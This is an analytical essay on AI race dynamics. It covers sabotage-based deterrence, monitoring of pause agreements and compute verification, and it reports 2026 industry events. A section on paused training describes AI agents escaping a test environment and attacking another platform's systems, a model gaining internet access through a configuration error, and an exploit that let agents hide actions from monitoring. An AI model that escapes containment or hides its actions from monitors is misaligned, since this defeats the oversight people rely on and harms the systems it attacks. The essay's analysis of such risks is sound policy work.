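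Advanced AI could shift power unusually fast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead might grow rapidly once one side automated AI research, and then become an economic and military advantage. Katzke and Futerman expect the state that is behind to feel justified in attacking, unless it thinks its chance of winning the race is good enough.

### Weapons that deter and weapons that provoke

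Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, show that more destructive weapons may not make war less attractive when each side is unsure how the other sees the situation.

In the working-paper version, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008) let two groups choose repeatedly between peace and attack until one of them attacks. If moving means attacking, the payoffs are the familiar ones: L for attacking a peaceful rival, F for being attacked while peaceful, W for permanent peace and M when both attack at once. They assume that L > M > F. When both sides know all the payoffs, peace is an equilibrium if W is at least L. F doesn't affect this condition because neither side expects an attack in a peaceful equilibrium. Adding weapons on both sides lowers L, so it always makes peace easier to sustain.

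Now suppose that each side makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth, and attacks if the estimate is below some cut-off. A side whose estimate is just above the cut-off can't tell whether its rival's is just below. It has to consider what would happen if it held back and the rival attacked. This fear affects the outcome even when the errors are tiny. For two equal sides, peace survives only if

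W − L > M − F

Peace must be risk-dominant as well as an equilibrium, which means a side must lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it saves by attacking a rival that is also attacking. Schelling's payoffs are exactly at the threshold, since both differences are 0.5.

More weapons can raise the right-hand side faster than the left, as in this invented example:

| Weapons on both sides | L | M | F | W needed with full information | W needed with slight doubt |
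|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 13 |
| Extremely destructive | −50 | −55 | −56 | −50 | −49 |

If peace is worth 12, it holds despite doubt in the first and last rows but not in the middle one. Intermediate weapons reduce the attacker's payoff by only 1 but the victim's by 4, so the fear of being attacked first outweighs the extra loss from attacking. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars. The result depends on how quickly damage rises as weapons accumulate, which they assume rather than measure.

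Under doubt, peace may also hold between unequal sides when it would fail between equals, provided the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by launching one. But weapon stocks never change in this model, and a side that expects to become the weaker one still has Powell's reason to attack.

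In an experiment reported in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), by contrast, a balance of power helped to keep the peace. Pairs of participants earned money over several rounds and could spend some of it on weapons. The player with more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the other's earning potential and any ability to hit back. Balance may have helped partly because only the better-armed player could strike. Deterrence was also stronger when players could not see each other's weapon stocks.

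The ability to disable an AI project would probably belong in the middle row of the table if the victim lost its lead and the attacker suffered little harm. It would move towards the last row only if the victim could retaliate severely.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument that such threats would support restraint is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarize it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance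 in AI with preventive sabotage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. If they are right, a state would have little reason to race for dominance, because its rivals would disable its project before it succeeded.

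For this to work, rivals must be able to see a project's progress and recognize when it has become intolerable. They must also be able to disable it for long enough to matter. Finally, the fighting must be likely to stay limited, or they would not dare to attack. These requirements can pull against each other. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 if the project succeeded in bringing dominance:

| Stage of the project | Chance that it would bring dominance | Chance that sabotage would stop it | Expected loss that sabotage avoids |
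|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 18 |
| Late | 60% | 20% | 12 |

If the rival expects to lose 15 through retaliation, it will attack only in the middle stage. If it expects to lose 20, it will never attack, so the threat is not credible. A 2 per cent chance of a war in which it would lose 1,000 is enough to make its expected loss 20.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat to attack a rival's project is credible, and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics of MAIM later in 2025. According to Patell and Guest, they argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. A state that expects to lose its independence might accept a serious risk of war. Writers disagree widely about how likely this is,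 and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

The case for attacking a rival's project depends largely on whether falling behind would be fatal. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, a state that came second could still deter an invasion with its nuclear weapons, so it would have less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centre.

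It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because AI systems improve in many steps and the same data centre can serve customers or train a system meant for military dominance. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI is dangerous and that faster development could improve stability by shortening it. That would help only if the arrival of AGI removed the reason to attack, but Powell's argument suggests that a rapid shift in power creates one. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead propose that states agree on an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses that both sides understand, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

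Attacking a state that is holding back does direct damage, and the expectation of such mistakes also weakens the threat of sabotage, because a state that may be attacked anyway has less reason to hold back. Suppose a state gets 100 if it races successfully, 20 if its rival disables the project, 60 if it holds back in peace and 10 if it holds back but is attacked anyway. If holding back is completely safe, a 50 per cent chance of sabotage makes racing no better than holding back. If a state that holds back still faces a 20 per cent chance of attack, the chance of sabotage for a state that races has to reach 62.5 per cent to have the same effect. If the chance of attack despite holding back is 40 per cent, the chance of sabotage for racing has to reach 75 per cent.

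A developer could also make its project harder to destroy by spreading the work over many sites, keeping copies of a trained model elsewhere and burying its most important facilities. After an attack, its researchers would still know what they had learned. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the variety of ways to interfere with a project, and on the fact that frontier development needs large data centres. That makes delay plausible, but an attack that only delays a project may have to be repeated, with a new risk of escalation each time. Their proposal to put data centres far from cities would reduce the deaths from a strike, but it would also make governments more willing to consider one.

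### Root's sequence of games

Root adds these pressures one at a time to a contest between the United States and China. The first game is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the two states sabotage each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilizing weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, followed by repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike. Root finds that each of these three additions makes competition and instability worse.

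The finding on repetition is surprising because the prospect of future punishment often supports cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could keep to a slower pace for this reason. A decisive weapon can undo this effect. In an invented example without such a weapon, each state earns 3 a round if both cooperate, 5 if it sabotages a cooperative rival, and 1 if both sabotage. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Permanent cooperation is worth 30, while cheating once and then facing sabotage forever is worth 14, so cooperation can last.

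If the cheater now has a 40 per cent chance of getting a decisive weapon, which would end the contest and be worth 60, cheating is worth 5 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 60 = 34.4, and cooperation fails. A state can't punish a rival that has already won. An option to strike first makes cooperation even harder, because a state that waits may lose its project, its weapons or both.

Only Root's last addition, the shared risks that accumulate over time, could make cooperation possible. These include misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems to others. In the invented example, a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which the cheater lost 50 would reduce the value of cheating to 29.4, just below the value of cooperation. Root expects the resulting cooperation to support nonproliferation, a narrower aim than an agreement to stop development. Cooperation also requires both governments to believe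 in the risk. A state that believed only its rival's systems were unsafe would have a stronger reason to attack.

### Promising not to use an advantage

A leader could try to remove its rivals' reason to attack without giving up its lead. Patell and Guest, of the research institutes GovAI and IAPS, ask how the United States might do this. They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would keep developing AI but commit not to threaten other states' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. They call the use of such power against another state's survival "trampling".

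The United States could send costly signals, such as tying its hands with a public promise that would be damaging to break. It could also give what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling on other countries' sovereignty very difficult or impossible. They also consider writing respect for that sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent certain capabilities, and changing who may authorize their use. More speculative ideas include escrow arrangements and systems that automatically degrade.

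Two problems limit what signals can achieve. First, power can shift. Suppose a government would lose 10 units of value in reputation if it broke a promise not to attack a weaker state. If it could gain only 8 by attacking today, the promise is believable. But if AI would later raise that gain to 100, an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Second, intentions can change. A sincere government can lose an election, and its own members may become more ambitious as dominance becomes achievable.

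Patell and Guest conclude that credible reassurance is difficult if everyone is certain that the United States alone will gain overwhelming power, but easier if rivals have doubts. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to trample others. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent. If the rival would start a war only above 10 per cent, lowering the last figure to 30 per cent would keep the peace by reducing the combined chance to 7.5 per cent. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of security.

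Private companies lead American AI development, but this may not reassure a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power. A company's pledge would therefore need government support, and a government pledge would have to cover what the government could obtain from companies.

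### Whether the threat supports restraint

A threat to disable AI projects supports restraint when a state that holds back can expect to be left alone, an attacker can expect serious retaliation, and neither side will soon lose its ability to respond. Nuclear deterrence comes closest to this when each side's weapons can survive a first strike. A rival may lose the ability to sabotage an AI project once the project succeeds, because a more capable AI system could find and repair the weaknesses that made sabotage possible. A rival that relies on sabotage then has to use it early. Knowing this, the leader has a reason to hide its work, hurry through the vulnerable period or disable the rival's means of attack first.

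The threat of sabotage is stronger when sabotage is cheap, deniable and unlikely to escalate, but these features also make it more tempting to attack a restrained rival. More severe retaliation would reduce that temptation but make the original threat less believable. If two states already distrust each other, the threat therefore seems more likely to give them another reason to act first than to sustain restraint by itself.

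Resilience avoids part of this problem. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem harder to damage and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. This raises F, the payoff from coming second, so a state has less to fear from waiting. The same protection would make sabotage less effective, and a government would have to decide whether to rely on resilience or sabotage.

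## How quickly and reliably a halt in AI development could be verified

A state that knows its rival has stopped has less reason to race or attack. The models use a single detection rate to describe how soon a state finds out about a violation. In practice, that rate depends on what inspectors can see, how often they look and how many violations they miss. Most of the models also assume that every reported violation is real, but inspectors may accuse a state that has kept its word.

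The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Inspectors need to know whether a developer produced its models in the way it declared, and whether those models meet the agreed rules. They also need to know whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

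A complete shutdown would be the easiest halt to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that known sites were switched off and search for hidden ones. A pause that let companies keep serving customers and doing safety research would be harder, because inspectors would have to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose inspectors visit a site once a month on average, at random times, and notice a violation on half of their visits. The detection rate is then 0.5 a month, so the average lag is two months. If they notice only one violation in ten, the lag is ten months. More generally,

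average lag = 1/(visits per month × chance of noticing) + time needed to confirm and respond

This formula assumes that each visit brings a fresh chance of detection, but inspectors never visit a site they don't know about. In the earlier breakout example, a cheater had to win at least half the time to break even. If a breakthrough took a year on average, an average detection lag of up to 12 months was enough to deter it. If the cheater also has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its site hidden throughout, the average lag for sites that inspectors can find has to fall to 4.8 months. If that chance is 50 per cent or more, no speed of detection is enough to deter cheating.

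False alarms can end an agreement even when both sides comply. Suppose each side undergoes one inspection a month, and each inspection has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation. If any such report ends the agreement, the agreement has a 21 per cent chance of collapsing within a year and a 70 per cent chance within five.

Requiring a second, independent check to confirm every alarm would cut the five-year risk to about 1 per cent. But if each check detects half of all violations, both will detect the same one only a quarter of the time, and the average detection lag will double from two months to four.

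### What states will pay for monitoring

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks how much monitoring would deter two states from breaking a pause, and whether they would pay for it. One state is six months ahead of the other in AI. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, the detection rate per month. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays 27m and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret.

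Before the cost of monitoring, and if nobody discovers a violation in time, each state's payoffs are:

| Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about risk and power. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state.

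Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a state that discovers a violation in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. Compared with complying, cheating gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32 per cent chance of discovery in time is enough to deter it.

The rival has to make that discovery within the response window, w. For a cheating follower, Gan sets this equal to the time it would need to overtake a leader that stood still, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. The chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

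m ≥ 0.383/w

With a 12-month window, monitoring deters cheating if the average detection lag is no more than 31 months. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each state than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. That buys an average lag of 18 months at best, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks during the pause even though neither side's technology advances, because both states keep adding chips and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore make the same progress in less time.

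| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Longest average lag that deters it, in months | Each side's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the payoff from a monitored pause falls below 1.0, the payoff from racing, so neither state would renew the agreement on these terms. Gan also shows how this date moves when the assumptions change:

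| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
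| The two are equal, and a breakout succeeds after 12 months' worth of progress | 12.4 |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both states. States that are nearly equal have the hardest task because a cheater has less ground to make up. Gan takes the growth in computing power as given, but nothing else shortens the window in the model, so an agreement that also stopped the construction of new data centres would keep the window from shrinking.

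### How far to trust the clock

The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that a follower wins once it overtakes the leader's frozen technology. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the final milestone first, so this assumption makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The game also has a single round, in which a state that starts to cheat cannot stop, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

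The game assumes milder dangers than the simulation does. With the simulation's 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, a state that discovered a violation would at first do better to keep waiting than to restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement could then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

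In this model, deterrence also offers little protection against a state that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that rate to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require an average lag of about five months and lower each state's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

Gan leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm sends two honest states back to racing, the expected gain from the agreement falls from 1.5 to 1.35. This makes cheating relatively more attractive and reduces what each state will give up to prevent it. The shortest workable window rises from 6.9 months to 9.8, so the agreement can hold only until about month 8. If the chance of a false alarm is 20 per cent, the window has to be 13.6 months, and the agreement cannot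 begin.

### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that could each, if fully developed, confirm compliance on their own. One uses security features built into AI chips. Another uses network taps attached to the chips to intercept the data passing between them, and a third uses attached sensors to measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Their report focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for months and contains little about small ones.

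| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Feasible now | Does not locate chips already sold |
| Inspecting known data centres | Ready | Cannot easily show what a running chip is doing |
| Searching by satellite | Works for large sites | Misses small or disguised ones |
| Checks built into chips | Years away | States may not trust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps and sensors | Need development | A cheater may be able to disguise its work |
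| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Ready | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |

**Chip accounting.** New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

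**Finding hidden sites.** A site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognized every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner concealed it carefully, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

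How quickly inspectors must find such a site depends on where the agreement sets its limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. A hidden site with 10,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would take about a month to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The same site would pass the lowest limit in three days but take eight years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the highest in less than ten months.

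**Inspection.** Seven of the eight proposals in that comparison include on-site inspectors, who can count chips, check serial numbers and confirm that machines are switched off. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also classes remote video inspections as relatively established, including live tours in which an auditor directs the camera. It suggests using export controls to test tools that a later international agreement would need.

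Evaluators who worked permanently inside a laboratory would shorten the lag further, since they could question staff and follow projects day to day. They would be most useful for detecting forbidden work at a declared site. They could do little about a secret site, and a laboratory might learn to work around them or win their sympathy.

Checks on what chips are doing are the least developed part of verification and the most important for a pause that leaves chips running. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If work began now, they would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. Current chips count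 their operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and a determined state could probably tamper with them.

Software can recognize AI training from patterns of power and network use, with 95 per cent accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to deceive it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If the software were equally accurate for permitted and forbidden work, and 10 of every 1,000 jobs were forbidden, it would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 permitted jobs. About five out of six alarms would then be false. Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for methods that rely on power use alone.

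Ansari argues that monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves a trace. The agreement could then treat tampering as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors do with broken seals. This would make cheating easier to detect, although an accidental equipment failure could look like tampering.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how quickly they expose a violation depends on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the first report takes six months on average. If only 20 know, it takes five years. A secret project that used AI systems for most of its research would need fewer people, so whistleblowing may become less effective. Intelligence agencies can also look for violations without the other state's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they know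 about one, which makes it harder to convince anyone else.

Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three independent methods each had an average lag of 12 months, their combined average lag would be four months. The gain is smaller if the same evasion defeats several of them, as a well-hidden site would defeat both inspectors and on-chip checks. Modestly faster verification may also tempt distrustful rivals to wait for proof instead of stopping together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

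A complete shutdown of known data centres looks verifiable with existing methods, but a selective pause does not yet, at least between states determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that such states could get around the technical layers of verification until there has been much more research and testing.

### What better algorithms do to compute limits

Every method that counts or locates chips works only if dangerous AI development needs many of them. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. Better chips also fit more computing power into a smaller building, and new training methods make it easier to spread work over several sites.

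Suppose the computing power needed for a forbidden system halves every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. Today its site would be very hard to hide, but by then it would look like an ordinary commercial building. The agreement would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power to cover the same danger, and each reduction would bring more sites and owners under inspection.

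Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites become more expensive as the limit falls, but they still work because inspectors know which chips to watch. Restricting research into more efficient algorithms as well would slow the fall in the limit, but inspectors would then have to monitor ideas and small experiments, which leave far fewer traces than data centres.

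Gan's window shrinks because a cheater has more chips each month. Better algorithms are a separate problem because they reduce the number of chips a cheater needs. If both happen during a pause, an agreement will run out of time sooner than Gan's figures suggest.

### What inspectors reveal to an enemy

Inspection can also make a state easier to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that the other side can exploit the information, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

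In their model, one state may try to arm in secret and the other may respond with war or weapons of its own. Let λ be the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let S be the total value that the agreement saves, G the arming state's gain from having the weapon instead of being punished, and k the cost of trying. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, an agreement without inspections can hold when

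[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the other state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it detects a violation and withdraws the offer. With λ = 10 per cent, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 20, the chance of detection must be at least 33 per cent.

Suppose intelligence alone gives a 10 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and inspections could supply the other 23 percentage points needed. Inspections would also show the inspecting state where its rival was weak, making an attack more valuable. Suppose that state gets 50 from keeping the agreement and, without inspections, 40 from attacking. If each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.5 to the value of an attack, attacking becomes worth 51.5 and the agreement fails. If each point adds only 0.2, attacking is worth 44.6 and the agreement can hold.

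Coe and Vaynman find this tradeoff in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armaments in general. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

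Coe and Vaynman consider the budgetary cost of inspections negligible compared with the cost of arms races and war, while in Gan's game that cost determines how long an agreement can last. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states could afford much more monitoring than Gan's game allows, but might refuse it because of what it would reveal. Gan acknowledges that the game leaves out this security risk.

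AI appears to be a difficult case. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily observers can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy depend on them. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish in this way and widely used, including drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but its uses are narrow enough that states could accept inspectors without exposing much else.

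An AI data centre may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and armed forces on the same chips. Inspectors who checked what the chips were running could learn about all of these users and about the models, which a rival might want to steal. They could also learn how to sabotage the site, so a state that feared preventive attack would be especially reluctant to let them in. Checking limits on the number and size of data centres would reveal less than checking limits on what the chips may do, because satellites can already see the largest sites.

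Technology might ease the tradeoff between verification and secrecy. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined. The devices would check a developer's records and report whether it had complied, without revealing its models, data or code. They would protect commercial and military secrets better than ordinary inspections, provided neither side had hidden a weakness in them, but they would not conceal where the data centres were.

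### When monitoring shows that a rival is close

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that monitoring stabilizes a race early on but can trigger a rush to deploy near the end. If inspectors confirm that a rival will be unable to deploy AGI for years, the leader has no reason to hurry and can put safety first. If they report that the rival is nearly ready, a state that is behind may immediately deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

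Tan doesn't derive this result formally, but it fits the payoffs in his model. In the earlier example, where a disaster would lower each side's payoff by 100, deploying was the better choice only if a state thought its rival was more than 82 per cent likely to deploy. A state that put the chance at 50 per cent would wait. If inspectors' reports that the rival was preparing to deploy raised that estimate to 90 per cent, the state would deploy first.

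The sprint is a danger mainly when monitoring reveals progress without restraining it. Under a verified halt, a rival close to AGI is not necessarily about to deploy it. But the rival could break out faster, so the other state would have to detect a restart sooner, and might not trust the inspectors to do so.

Tan's remedy is to combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a lagging state has less to lose by coming second. If inspectors reported only on compliance, that state would also have less reason to panic, although its own spies might still tell it how close its rival was.

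## Where frontier AI departs from the models

*Racing to Ruin* assumes two identical firms that both know how dangerous the technology is and what they gain by improving it. A firm that stops does so permanently, and the danger ends when the second firm stops. Events in 2026 fit these assumptions poorly, though not every difference makes restraint harder.

### Pauses that ended

OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment in July. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration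 error, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would concede a race. A company determined to win would also want to fix a test environment that agents can escape, because escaped agents can damage its reputation and expose it to lawsuits. OpenAI spent the second pause having teams of agents try to break out, then fixed the flaws they found. It did not make either pause depend on what its rivals did, and 11 days is short compared with a lead measured in months.

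Suppose a rival thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that OpenAI is "ordinary", meaning that it would stop for good if it knew its rival had. Suppose also that an ordinary firm would pause for such repairs 90 per cent of the time, and a firm that never concedes would do so 80 per cent of the time. Seeing the pause would then raise the rival's estimate only to 27 per cent. A year-long halt would be far more informative. If half of ordinary firms would halt for a year, but only a tenth of the others would, the estimate would rise to about 63 per cent.

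OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that relied on such announcements would have learned of the restart 22 days late, a delay twice as long as the pause.

A firm will pause more readily if it can restart, but its rivals learn less from such a pause, so reversible pauses could either increase or reduce restraint.

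### Statements and commitments

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if every competitor joined it. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours.

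A firm gives up little by making such a statement while its condition remains unmet. In the earlier trust dilemma, where joint restraint gives each side 10, a firm that had decided to race would still want its rival to hold back, because it would then get 8 instead of 4, so it would make the same promise as a sincere firm. The statements still give the firms a shared proposal to coordinate on, which makes restraint slightly easier.

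Martin thinks the companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if assurance alone would be enough, they are in a trust dilemma, because a true prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties. The executives' statements in September don't establish which dilemma the companies face.

Amodei's proposal is also narrower than a halt, because training would continue during all three of its steps. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists them: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally global coordination. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants tighter chip controls to widen that lead.

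Some steps demand more of a company than a statement does. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing public share sales at valuations above a trillion dollars, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. The delay is costly, but it does not slow research. Letting in evaluators is closer to a real commitment, because they may find things the company would rather hide. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

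The US government responded to the September statements by rejecting a slowdown. Donald Trump argued that the United States must not lose its lead, and told the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The text is 308 words long (KSL, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*) and calls for safety protocols and internal monitoring teams. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law".

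China sounded more favourable to international rules than the United States. Xi Jinping said in the summer that AI should always remain under human control, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Neither leader offered to limit his own country's development, and Xi's position is easier for the country that is behind to take.

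The two governments did agree on smaller things. In September they announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

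These agreements resemble the narrow ones that Amodei considers feasible, in which cheating would not give one side a decisive military advantage. They can make restraint easier by reducing misunderstandings and false alarms. But they cover only how each side uses AI or what it tells the other, while the race to develop AI continues.

### More firms, each with less to spend on safety

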